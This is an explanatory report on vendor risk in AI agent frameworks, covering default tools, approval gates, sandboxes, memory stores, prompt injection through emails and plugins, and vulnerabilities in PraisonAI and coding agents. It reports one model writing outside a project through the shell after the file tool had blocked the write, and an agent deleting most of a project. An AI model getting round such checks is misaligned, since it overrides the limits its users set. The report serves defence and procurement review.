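# Assessing the Risk of Third-Party AI Agent Frameworks: Default Tools, Memory and Trust in External Content

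## What does a buyer inherit from an agent framework?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or editing a file, and using each result to choose the next action. The model on its own only produces text. An agent framework is software that turns that text into actions. It runs the model in a loop, passes it inputs, executes its tool calls and stores its state. Engineers use "scaffolding" to mean everything around the model: the prompts, tool list, permission checks, memory and control loop.

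Few companies write all of this themselves. Some use a hosted framework, which the vendor runs and updates on its own servers. Others use a self-hosted framework, often open source, which they install, configure and patch themselves. Either way, the buyer inherits the vendor's choices, mostly as defaults, which are settings that apply unless the buyer changes them.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists three ways in which securing an agent differs from securing a chatbot. Agents hold delegated authority, keep state from one step to the next, and read web pages, emails and documents that may contain instructions aimed at them. Each difference corresponds to a group of framework defaults: which tools are on, what the framework stores, and which inputs it treats as trusted.

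### One request through the loop

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department asks an agent to find an overdue invoice from a printing supplier and draft a reply.

The framework first assembles the context, the text that the model receives in one call. The clerk's sentence is a small part of it. The framework adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the clerk usually never sees), tool descriptions, the conversation so far and any stored notes. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, the Copilot command-line agent sends the model the full history on every call, including earlier tool results. The vendor has already decided what its system prompt contains and which files the framework loads without being asked. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview*, the guide to a library for building agents, lists skills, commands and memory among the material that loads automatically from two folders.

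The model then proposes a tool call. A tool is a function that the model can ask the framework to run, such as sending email or querying a database. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, compares tools to functions in a programming language, which take parameters and return an output. Here the model might propose a mailbox search with the supplier's name as the parameter. The model chooses from a list of tools initially written by the vendor. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes built-in tools for reading and editing files, running shell commands, searching the web and starting further agents. Buyers can add tools through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. An agent's tool exposure is the set of tools it can call, together with the credentials and reach of each one. A feature list may not show whether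 a tool reads one shared inbox or every inbox in the company.

Next the framework checks the proposal and runs it. The check may be an approval gate, which stops the framework until a person allows the action. The framework may also run the tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent can reach. Both serve least privilege, the principle of giving an agent only the access its task needs. By default, Anthropic's library calls an approval function when the agent tries to use a tool that the developer has not pre-approved, and it refuses the call if the developer has not written that function. But the library sets no default limit on the number of rounds or on spending, and Anthropic recommends that developers set a budget for agents in production.

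The search finds the supplier's email, and the framework places its text in the context beside the clerk's request. If the model follows instructions hidden in the email, or in other content the agent reads, such as a web page, this is called an indirect prompt injection. What those instructions can make the agent do depends on the framework's trust posture, the stated or implied rules by which it decides what each source of input may cause. Such rules need provenance, a record of where a piece of content or a tool call came from. Anthropic's library does not clear the context between rounds, so the supplier's email stays in the context for much or all of the session.

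Finally, the framework stores information. It may save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state that someone can use to inspect or resume a run. It may also have memory persistence, which means that it keeps information from one session and that information affects later ones. Anthropic's library writes transcripts to the local disk, and a resumed session restores the files read and the actions taken. When a conversation nears the context limit, the library automatically summarises the older part, and the summary may omit specific early instructions. If a clerk began with "send nothing without asking me", the agent could lose that rule halfway through a long task. Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the library reinserts with every request.

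Attackers can also plant false or hostile content in what an agent stores and later reads back, which is called memory poisoning. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that such content can persist, spread and resist cleanup.

The loop repeats until the model answers without proposing a tool call. A simple question takes a round or two, and a complex task can take dozens of calls. The vendor's decisions apply each time, mostly without the clerk seeing them.

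### Three forms of purchase

The type of product determines how many of these decisions a buyer can revise. A code library, such as Anthropic's Agent SDK or the open-source LangGraph, gives programmers the agent loop as a component for their own software. A low-code builder lets business staff assemble an agent from menus and text fields on the vendor's platform. A hosted agent, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, comes ready to use and runs on the vendor's machines. The table shows the usual division of control between buyer and vendor, though a particular product or contract can change it.

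| | Code library | Low-code builder | Finished hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Buyer chooses; the vendor's default may apply if it does not | Vendor chooses, or offers a list | Vendor chooses, sometimes with options |
| **Tools** | Vendor may supply a basic set; buyer allows, blocks and adds | Vendor supplies a catalogue; buyer picks for each agent | Vendor sets the core tools; buyer may connect accounts |
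| **Memory** | Vendor's code determines what it writes; buyer holds the storage | Vendor stores; buyer selects knowledge sources | Vendor stores; buyer has the controls the product offers |
| **Updates** | Buyer installs each version | Vendor, on its own schedule | Vendor, on its own schedule |
| **Logs** | Buyer collects and keeps them | Vendor keeps them; buyer sees a run history | Vendor keeps them; buyer sees what the product displays |

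The same vendor may offer more than one form. Anthropic sells the library, which runs in the customer's own process, and a service called Managed Agents, which customers call from their own code while Anthropic runs the agent and the sandbox. A reviewer therefore can't determine who holds the logs from the vendor's name alone.

### HubSpot Breeze, a joint product

The middle column is the hardest to assess because two parties build the agent together. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, uses HubSpot's Breeze as its example. HubSpot's software holds a company's contacts, deals and correspondence, and Breeze lets the company build agents that use these records. The customer fills in ready-made prompt templates and sets permissions and triggers. HubSpot supplies the templates and tools, and its platform automatically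 selects an OpenAI model. The Index describes the deployed agent as "a joint product of the platform and the business user". Neither party fully controls or sees the other's share. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

Breeze required approval for actions by default, but an agent that started automatically, for example after a change in the data, could run in the background without approval. Two customers who kept this default could therefore have different oversight, depending on how they started their agents.

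HubSpot's pre-built agents come with default inputs, instructions and tools that customers cannot edit, delete or rearrange, according to its *Use tools in Breeze studio*, updated in July 2026. When a customer adds a tool that takes actions, a review step is on by default, but the customer can switch it off. Customers who build their own agents set the instructions, actions, knowledge and inputs themselves, according to HubSpot's *Create and customize agents in the agent builder*. Every user in the account can run such an agent unless someone changes the access setting.

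Breeze's 2026 builder includes web browsing and MCP connections to external systems among its actions. Staufer and colleagues' view that Breeze was naturally sandboxed by its focus on internal databases therefore needs updating. According to HubSpot's *Meet Agent Hub and Agent Builder*, schedules, contact updates, third-party integrations and webhooks (automatic messages from other systems) can all start an agent. Customers can still build a confined agent, but they now have to choose to confine it.

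### What a vendor questionnaire covers

Vendor risk assessment is how an organisation decides whether a supplier's product is safe enough to use, and on what conditions. A reviewer typically establishes what data the supplier will handle and how much harm a failure would do, places the supplier in a risk tier, sends it a questionnaire and collects certificates and reports. These often include a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines a service company's controls, and certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The questions are sensible, such as whether the supplier encrypts data, who can access it and whether an outside firm tests the defences.

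HubSpot would do well on a security questionnaire. Its product page, *Agent Builder*, lists encryption, least-privilege access controls, logging, penetration tests and SOC 2 Type 2 audits. These concern how HubSpot looks after the data. The page also tells customers, "You set the guardrails". The buyer's own account settings determine whether an agent may rewrite customer records without review, who may start it, and whether it also reads web pages. A questionnaire sent to HubSpot cannot cover those settings, so a product can pass even if nobody at either company has examined the agent's configuration.

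In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) divide a system's authority into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights. Access control governs only the first. The other three need what they call action control, which applies at the moment of the action. For example, an agent with permission to edit customer records can pass every access check and still overwrite a thousand of the wrong records.

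An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine proposes sorting agents by autonomy: those that only read, those that suggest an action and wait for approval, and those that act alone. It suggests asking vendors about the actions an agent can take, the permissions of its connectors, the audit trail and the defences against misuse. The article presents no data, but its questions cover matters that a certificate leaves out. The tiers are harder to apply to Breeze, where one switch can move an agent from the second tier to the third. The tier therefore depends on the agent's configuration, which the reviewer has to check.

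The certificates still have value, because a supplier that does not encrypt data is a poor place for customer records, however carefully someone configures the agent. Documents about the underlying model are less reassuring. Staufer and colleagues warn that these documents can give buyers false assurance, because an agent's risks also depend on its tools and autonomy. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card (a published safety report) specific to that agent.

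### The confused deputy

In computer security, a "confused deputy" problem is one in which every permission check passes but the outcome is still wrong. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates it with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, let users name a file for optional debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not change. In the version told in a University of Texas lecture, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a user named the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked only whether the compiler could write to the file, and did not distinguish between the authority the compiler had from the user and the authority it had from the system.

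A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone else causes to misuse its authority. The clerk's agent is one because it can read the company's mail and perhaps prepare payments. The person who wrote the supplier's email can do neither, but the email reaches the model that directs the agent's tools. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology does not distinguish instructions from data. Training and detection are attempts to add that distinction. If these can fail, the damage has to be limited by restricting the agent's authority.

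Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tested what happens without such a limit. They built a small runtime that follows what they regard as common practice. The main agent has one broad credential, which it passes unchanged to its helpers, and the model itself decides whether an action is allowed. A hijacked agent succeeded in all four of their attack scenarios, including the confused deputy. They then examined LangGraph 1.2.10, CrewAI 1.15.13 and AutoGen 0.7.5, and found that none of these frameworks confines an agent's authority by default, so developers have to add that limit themselves.

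In a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised helper could reach all of them with the broad credential, but only 1.5 on average when each handover narrowed it. The ratio follows from the simulation's design and can't be used to predict results at a real company, but there too, the more a shared credential opens, the more damage is possible. The comparison of frameworks calls for caution because Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill this gap, and because they ran code only for LangGraph and relied on inspection for the other two. They also acknowledge that none of the three is presented as an authorisation system.

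The same pattern can occur in an ordinary product. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, describes a procurement agent with broad permissions that the organisation reviewed only at deployment. As a result, an attacker who compromised one minor tool could approve payments.

### Defaults that the buyer means to change

The vendor's defaults matter even to a competent buyer who plans to configure the product properly, because a buyer can only change settings it knows about. Some defaults are visible switches, like HubSpot's review step. Others are missing restrictions, such as the lack of a spending limit or a credential whose permissions nobody narrowed, and these may not appear in any menu. HubSpot's pre-built agents also have defaults that customers cannot edit, so the buyer should decide before signing whether to accept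 them or do without the agent.

Defaults can also protect the buyer. Anthropic's library refuses unapproved calls and HubSpot asks for review, but a team in a hurry can turn off either protection. Everyday use also tends to weaken such protections. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) studied 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and that none of them offers a principled way to narrow the permissions again.

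Vendor updates can change an agent after a buyer has reviewed it. HubSpot moved its Breeze Studio agents to GPT-5 on January 12, 2026, according to the agency blog Digital Applied. Rework's *Before You Turn on HubSpot's Breeze Agents* (2026) reports that in March HubSpot added a control that lets administrators require review before an agent writes to a customer record, or exempt certain writes. Both are second-hand reports of routine product changes. A customer that had finished its review in December 2025 would have tested a different model and approved a configuration without the March control. The vendor picks the initial value of any new control. An update can also return an existing setting to the vendor's value, so a buyer that changed a default has to check that its change is still in place.

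A buyer that hosts an agent framework itself still inherits the framework's default settings. Anthropic says that if a developer using its library doesn't name a model, the choice depends on the login method and the subscription. Two departments with identical code can therefore run different models. Naming the model in the configuration prevents this. To track the other settings, the buyer needs a dated list of them, including those it left unchanged, to compare with the product after each release.

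## Which tools and permissions are on by default?

A reviewer drawing up a dated list of an agent's settings can start with its tool exposure, because this limits what a mistaken or hijacked agent can do. A product page may give only the tools' names, but exposure also depends on whose account each tool uses, when a person has to approve a call, which files and networks the tool can reach, what the agent passes to its helpers, and who can start the agent.

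### The parts of tool exposure

The tool list can change after installation. Coding agents, which edit and run software on a developer's machine, accept plugins, which are packages of extra tools and instructions that users install from a marketplace. A company can review one version of a plugin and "pin" it so that the agent installs only that version. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes a flaw in this mechanism. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not check that the code they fetched was the pinned version, so an attacker who controlled a plugin's source could replace the reviewed code. AIR, the security firm that found the flaw, says that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the replacement could arrive without any action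 by the user. Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed the flaw. Background updating is a separate setting, and a reviewer should record it because it determines whether the agent keeps using the tools the company approved.

Each tool also runs under some identity, which determines what it can access. The clerk's mail search might use the clerk's own login, a shared service account or an administrator's key. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, explains how developers can give the agent the signed-in user's credentials to act on that user's behalf, but developers have to write that part themselves.

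Credentials can be exposed beyond the tool that needs them. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI (the command-line version of Codex) and Gemini CLI with the same model. It found that a program running under any of the three could read secrets, such as API keys, from another program run by the same user. When asked to read such a secret, the model printed it in all five runs under Codex CLI and in four of five under Claude Code, but masked it every time under Gemini CLI. In all three products, the secret was protected only if the model masked it.

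A reviewer needs to know which tools an approval gate covers, what the approver sees, and whether some runs skip the gate, as HubSpot's background runs did. The main question about a sandbox is whether it contains the whole agent or only the commands that one tool runs. Network access needs its own entry because an agent confined to one folder may still be able to contact any machine on the company network. Delegation also needs its own entry because many agents start sub-agents to handle part of a task, and these may receive all of the parent agent's permissions or only some.

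Finally, some frameworks run a server that lets other programs send requests to the agent. Two settings control who can use it: authentication, which requires a password, key or token, and the network address on which the server listens. A server that listens only on the local machine cannot be reached from other machines, while one that listens on all network interfaces accepts connections from anywhere the firewall permits.

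### Defaults in agent frameworks

A protection can be on by default, off by default or left to the developer. If it is on, the framework applies it until someone disables it. If it is off, the framework includes it but someone has to enable it. If it is left to the developer, it does not exist until the developer writes or configures it. A reviewer can find the first two kinds in the product's settings but has to look for the third in the buyer's own code.

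| Framework | Protection | What happens if nobody changes anything | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, with LangChain's approval add-on (documentation covers langchain 1.4.6) | Approval before a tool call | No approval; the developer adds the gate and lists the tools | Left to the developer |
| LangGraph on LangChain's hosted service (undated) | Authentication on the agent's server | The server requires an API key | On |
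| LangGraph, self-hosted (undated) | Authentication on the agent's server | None | Left to the developer |
| LangGraph development server (undated) | Restricted network address | The server listens on the local machine only | On |
| LangGraph 1.2.10, CrewAI 1.15.13, AutoGen 0.7.5 | Limit on the agent's authority | None | Left to the developer |
| Claude Agent SDK (undated) | Approval for tools not approved in advance | The library refuses the call | On |
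| HubSpot's pre-built agents (July 2026) | Review of action tools that a customer adds | The agent waits for review | On |
| PraisonAI 2.5.6 to 4.6.33, older server | Authentication on the agent's server | None | Off |

The row for LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen comes from Dantuluri and Sundi's comparison of the three. LangChain's pages don't list a date or a LangGraph version, so a buyer who relies on them should save a dated copy.

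Other libraries also leave approval to the developer. In Deep Agents, LangChain's ready-made agent package, developers name the tools that need approval (*Human in the loop*). Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a similar component that developers add themselves. A vendor of any of these libraries can truthfully say on a questionnaire that the product supports human approval, even if the buyer's agent never requests it.

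LangChain's *Human in the loop* guide to the LangGraph add-on shows that tools can run without approval even with the gate in place. The gate stops only the tools on its list, so if a team adds a payment tool but forgets to list it, the agent can make payments without review. A developer can also attach a condition, such as requiring approval only for payments above £1,000. The framework checks the condition again when the agent resumes after the pause. If the result has changed, the tool runs and the framework ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. This could happen with a payment in euros if the exchange rate moved while the request waited. LangChain tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call.

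Reviewers can approve, edit, reject or reply to a tool call. LangChain warns against using a reply to refuse a call, because the model receives the reply as a successful result. If a reviewer replies "do not send this" instead of rejecting the call, the model may proceed as if the email had been sent.

The security organisation OWASP publishes *Insecure Agent Samples*, a set of deliberately unsafe programs that show how misconfiguring LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and other frameworks leads to known types of vulnerability. A development team can use them to learn what a missing protection looks like in code.

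### Defaults in coding agents

Coding agents have far more tools on by default than a library does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the default file protections in six coding agents. The first two columns of the table cover the agents' built-in file tools, and the last two cover the shell tool, which runs terminal commands.

| Coding agent | Changing project files | Files outside the project | Command filter | Sandbox for commands |
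|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | About 150 rules | Off |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write | 120 rules | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 rules | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | 75 rules | Off |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | 122 rules | Off |

"With fallback" means that if a command fails in the sandbox, the agent offers to run it again outside the sandbox. The user can therefore remove the protection with one click, and is most likely to see that offer when the sandbox is blocking their work.

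None of the six has strict defaults throughout. Codex CLI and Cursor had the sandbox on but let the agent change project files without asking. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot asked before each change but left the sandbox off. Which combination is safer depends on the buyer. A team with good backups may not mind unapproved edits within a project, while a team whose laptops hold customer credentials will want the sandbox.

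The number of rules in a filter is a poor guide to its strength, because a filter compares the text of a command with a list of patterns, and many different commands can delete the same file. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 52 of them, a filter had checked the wording of a command but missed its effect.

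### PraisonAI

PraisonAI is an open-source framework for running several agents together. OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reproduces PraisonAI's security advisory about an older server that came with the product. The server had authentication hard-coded to off, so its login check accepted every request. When an operator started it directly, it also listened on all network interfaces. Anyone who could reach it could see which agents the operator had set up and start their workflow without a password or token. The flaw, CVE-2026-44338, affected versions 2.5.6 to 4.6.33.

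PraisonAI already had a newer, safer command for the same job, which listened only on the local machine and could require a key. But according to Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, its sample deployment configuration still combined an open network address with disabled authentication, without a warning, so operators who copied it got an unsafe setup.

The server ignored the caller's message and ran the workflow the operator had configured, so the damage depended on that workflow. A stranger could run up the operator's bill for model use by calling an agent that summarises news. If the workflow wrote files, sent messages or queried internal data, the stranger could make it do so repeatedly.

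How soon attackers reacted depends on which publication counts as disclosure. Clark, who directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, counts from the advisory that GitHub published on 11 May 2026 at 13:56 UTC. Sysdig's monitoring systems recorded the first request aimed at the flaw 3 hours and 44 minutes later. But OSV's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026) gives 8 May as the publication date of the CVE record, which already described the flaw, so the request came a little over three days after the first public notice. It was sent by an automated scanner, which asked for the list of agents and confirmed that the server answered without a token. The scanner did not start the workflow, so this was not a full attack. Clark thinks it was noting open servers for later use, which is plausible. Sysdig has a commercial interest because it sells tools for detecting attacks, but its timestamps are specific.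 A company that installs updates once a month would have been too slow whichever date is used.

Operators may not have been able to update at first. The advisory lists 4.6.34 as the fixed version, but Clark reports that 4.6.33 was still the newest release on PyPI, the main download site for Python software, when the advisory appeared. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026) also lists 4.6.33 as the newest version on 16 May. Until the fixed version was available, operators had to change the settings or block outside access to protect themselves.

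The same default then turned up elsewhere in PraisonAI. The command that generates a server for deployment left authentication off until version 4.6.40 (PYSEC-2026-465). In June, GitLab's *GHSA-x8cv-xmq7-p8xp* (2026) described a server, started another way, that accepted requests with no token or an obviously wrong one. GitLab's *GHSA-fq2m-6wqh-x44g* (2026) reported a third case, in version 4.6.48's interface for submitting jobs. The maintainers had repaired one server at a time, and a fix to one may leave the others open. A buyer therefore needs a list of every way a framework can start a server, with the authentication setting for each.

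Self-hosted LangGraph has no default authentication either, but its development server listens only on the local machine. LangChain warns that anyone could use that server if a developer put it on the public internet. A stranger can use either product's server only if it requires no credentials and is reachable over the network, and PraisonAI's older server met both conditions by default.

### Why a check inside one tool does not bind the process

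Suppose the accounts department gives its agent a shell tool, along with a file tool that blocks access to the payroll folder. The block is a few lines of code inside the file tool, which run only when the model calls that tool. If the model instead uses the shell tool to copy a payroll file, the framework starts a separate program, which requests the file from the operating system. The operating system checks whether the clerk's account may read the folder. If it may, the copy succeeds, and the file tool's check never runs.

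A limit on the whole agent has to be enforced beneath all the tools, at a point that every request must pass. A sandbox enforced by the operating system works this way because it applies to both the agent and the programs it starts. James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force set out three general requirements for a mechanism that checks access. It must run every time, the program it governs must not be able to alter it, and it must be simple enough to verify. Li and colleagues apply these criteria to agents and judge that a sandbox around the agent meets all three. A rule in the system prompt meets none of them, since the model may not follow it and hostile text in the same context can contradict it.

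The title of their study refers to ring 0, the most privileged level of a processor, where the core of an operating system runs. Ordinary programs run at a less privileged level. Li and colleagues argue that an agent has no such internal division, so its actions carry the user's full authority whether the model is following the user, a web page or a downloaded plugin.

To measure the gap, they took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart of each in coding agents and similar products. Eleven had an equivalent that worked in essentially the same way. Another 26 existed, but their protection depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that could be bypassed by another route. Fourteen worked differently enough that the usual reasoning no longer applies, for example because the agent can rewrite its own activity log. The remaining 65 were missing,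 including all six mechanisms for limiting resource use and five of the six for controlling network traffic.

The figure of 65 counts mechanisms for which Li and colleagues found no counterpart. Some of these, such as a debugger, do not protect anyone directly, and 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design. Most importantly, the agent runs on a real operating system that has these mechanisms, and a company can use them to confine the agent from outside. The count therefore indicates how little protection a buyer can expect inside the agent, while the exposure of a particular installation depends on the protections the company has put around it.

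### Thirteen experiments on three coding agents

Li and colleagues then tested 25 of the mechanisms on Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Each test ran in a fresh isolated container without internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the framework itself would block an action. In others, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol chose the tool calls, usually in five runs per test. The researchers tested several permission settings, from each product's default to a bypass mode that removes the approval step, and judged the outcome by inspecting the container afterwards.

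The file test reproduced the payroll problem. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder even in bypass mode, but a shell command in the same mode could write there, as it could in the other two products. When the real model was in control, Gemini CLI wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. The model did this to finish its task, with no attacker involved, so a buyer should expect the same behavior in ordinary use.

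Network checks had the same weakness. Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which machine their web-fetching tools were contacting, but didn't check connections made through the shell. The model reached an internal machine in all five runs under Codex CLI, which has no fetching tool of its own, and in one of five under Gemini CLI. It never tried under Claude Code. The researchers attribute this to the model's choice of action, so a buyer can't assume the next model would behave the same way.

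Sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions. In all 45 runs, across three products and three permission settings, a sub-agent could write outside the project exactly when its parent could. Splitting a job among sub-agents therefore doesn't limit what the agent can do unless the buyer narrows each sub-agent's permissions. Stopping a task was unreliable in two of the three products. Claude Code's stop function reported success while the process kept running, and Gemini CLI could list background tasks but had no tool for stopping them. Codex CLI stopped the right process. In separate experiments on stored state, all three products accepted a forged record when resuming a session.

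Some products let a second model approve actions in place of a person. Li and colleagues fed the approving models in Claude Code and Codex CLI broken or missing replies, and both products blocked the action every time, which is the safe way to fail. The approvers also let almost all harmless actions through. However, they read text written by the agent they are judging, and Codex CLI's approver also reads the agent's justification. Li and colleagues did not try to mislead the approvers, so it is still unknown how easily an attacker could.

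Of the 25 mechanisms, 16 behaved as the analysis had predicted and seven needed a more exact description. The other two had looked missing but existed in a weak form. Li and colleagues estimate that if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate, at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. That estimate is shaky because they tested mechanisms whose status was unclear from the documentation rather than a random sample. Five runs are also few, since five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent.

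The phrase "by default" in the title also needs qualifying, because the shell wrote outside the project under all three products in bypass mode, which a user has to select. In their default modes, Codex CLI had its sandbox and Claude Code asked for approval. The inheritance by sub-agents held in every mode. This matters to a buyer because, in some products, turning off the prompts may remove the only barrier between the shell and the rest of the machine.

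### Approved at one step, harmful at the next

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Novee presented flaws that arise when one part of an agent framework relies on another part's safety decision. Novee engineer Elad Meged tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the automated workflows that their vendors run on their own public code repositories. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he used the vendors' default configurations, and for Gemini CLI the one that Google's documentation recommends for untrusted input.

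The attacker's text arrived as an ordinary contribution to the project, but the flaws Meged identifies are in the framework around the model. In Claude Code's workflow, one component approved a read-only command because it looked harmless, and another published the output to a public page by default. Each decision was reasonable alone, but together they disclosed secrets, because even a command that only reads data can do harm when its output is public.

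When running a command, Gemini CLI did not enforce a restriction that the operator had configured. Google's advisory has the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker could have stolen a token with access to the product's main repository, and any code changed there could have reached every organisation that uses Gemini CLI, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026). In Codex, the sandbox protected a list of files, but a mistake in the read-only rules let an attacker change the one that holds the agent's standing instructions. Later stages of the workflow would then have followed the altered instructions. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, also lists credential theft and execution of an attacker's code among the possible consequences.

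When a protection starts can matter as much as its rules. Novee (2026) announced a separate talk on inputs that an agent accepts before its model receives a task, such as configuration files. In automated use, the agent may trust these inputs and act on them before the sandbox starts. Novee's main example was again a Gemini CLI flaw that Google has patched.

The vendors fixed all the flaws before Novee published them, so the findings do not show that current versions are vulnerable to the same attacks. Novee also sells this kind of testing. But the vendors know their products better than any customer does, and their own deployments failed with the settings they ship or recommend, so a buyer who keeps those settings has no reason to expect better. Meged advises teams to trace where the agent's output goes after approval and check whether the next step has wider access than the approver assumed.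 For the clerk's agent, that would mean checking whether a summary the clerk approved for internal use also feeds an automatic reply to the supplier.

### The case for permissive defaults

Vendors have good reasons for leaving restrictions off. An agent that cannot run a test or install a package is of little use to a programmer. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites, software builds and access to graphics processors. Agents also need files outside the project, since many programs keep their settings there.

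Approval gates have a drawback known as approval fatigue. One session can involve hundreds of file operations and commands, and people who have to approve each one stop reading the prompts or switch them off. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but gave the user no real idea of its effect. One Cursor user turned off the protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. On this evidence, a strict default can protect people less than a milder one if it annoys them enough to turn it off.

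The third argument is that developers should choose. A company may already have its own login system, and a framework's maker cannot know which one. LangChain presents the lack of default authentication in self-hosted LangGraph as flexibility, because the customer controls the whole security model.

Approval fatigue is a strong argument against frequent prompts, but it hardly applies to limits that work without them. Requiring a login for PraisonAI, for example, would only have meant that an operator had to set a key once. Developer choice does not require an open server either, because a framework can listen on the local machine until the developer picks a login system, as LangGraph's development server does. The argument from usefulness is stronger, but it applies mainly to work that someone can undo. In the reports where the outcome was known, 31 percent of the harm was easy to repair,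 for example from a saved version of the code, while 40 percent was beyond full recovery, as a leaked password would be.

These percentages come from public complaints and security reports, which over-represent cases where something went wrong, so they don't measure how often agents cause harm. Claude Code had the most reports of any product (97), but that may only reflect how many people use it.

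Zhong and colleagues also built a file system, YoloFS, that avoids part of the conflict. It lets the agent work freely but holds its changes aside until the user accepts them, and it asks for permission only when the agent tries to reach sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. The researchers were testing their own system, and it covers only files, so it cannot hold back a payment or an email to a supplier.

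A buyer can set different defaults for different actions on that basis. The clerk's agent could search invoices and draft replies without approval, so the clerk sees few prompts and has time to read them. Sending an email or preparing a payment would always need approval, including in background runs and when a sub-agent does it. The agent's server would require a login from the first day, since that adds no work for the clerk.

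## What does the framework remember, and who can change it?

An approval gate checks an action when the agent proposes it, but the agent may be proposing it because of something it stored weeks earlier. If the clerk's agent has stored a note about how a supplier likes to be paid, that note can influence every later payment to the supplier. A reviewer needs to know what the agent stores, who can add to or change those records, and who can delete them.

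### Six places where an agent keeps information

"Memory" can mean any of six stores, and one agent may use them all. Session history is the conversation so far, including tool results. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the agent's wider state, such as the step it has reached. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves a snapshot at each step and groups the snapshots into threads. A thread usually corresponds to one conversation or task, and an email the agent read early in a thread may appear in many of its snapshots.

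Long-term memory holds information for use in later sessions. IBM Developer recommends LangGraph's checkpoints for resuming a single workflow and its long-term store for user preferences and shared knowledge. Instruction files contain text, such as a team's rules for answering suppliers, that the framework loads when a session starts. A search index holds copies of documents, usually cut into short passages, so the framework can find text relevant to a request. Logs and traces record what happened during a run, often with the full text of prompts and tool results, and some frameworks send them to the vendor or a monitoring service.

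The table shows typical arrangements, though a product can differ on any of them.

| Store | Who writes | Who reads | How long it lasts | How to delete it | What keeps customers apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Session history** | Framework, after each message and tool result | Model, on every call | Until the session ends, or longer if the framework saves it | Delete the saved session | Session ID |
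| **Checkpoints** | Framework, at each step | Framework, when it resumes a run; developers | Until a restart or until someone deletes them, depending on the storage | Delete the whole thread | Thread ID |
| **Long-term memory** | Agent, users or the buyer's code | Model, in later sessions | Until someone deletes or replaces the entry | Find each entry, including summaries | Namespace or user ID |
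| **Instruction files** | Developers and administrators, sometimes the agent | Model, from the start of each session | Until someone edits the file | Edit the file and its saved versions | Often nothing, because all users share the file |
| **Search index** | Import job that copies documents | Model, through a search tool | Until the next import or deletion | Delete the document and its passages | Search filters or separate indexes |
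| **Logs and traces** | Framework or monitoring service | Developers, and the vendor if it receives them | As long as the holder keeps them | Ask the holder or shorten the retention period | Access rights in the logging system |

Instruction files are easy to overlook because they look like configuration, but they affect every session, so anyone who can edit one can influence all of an agent's users. The Codex flaw that Novee presented at Black Hat exposed an instruction file.

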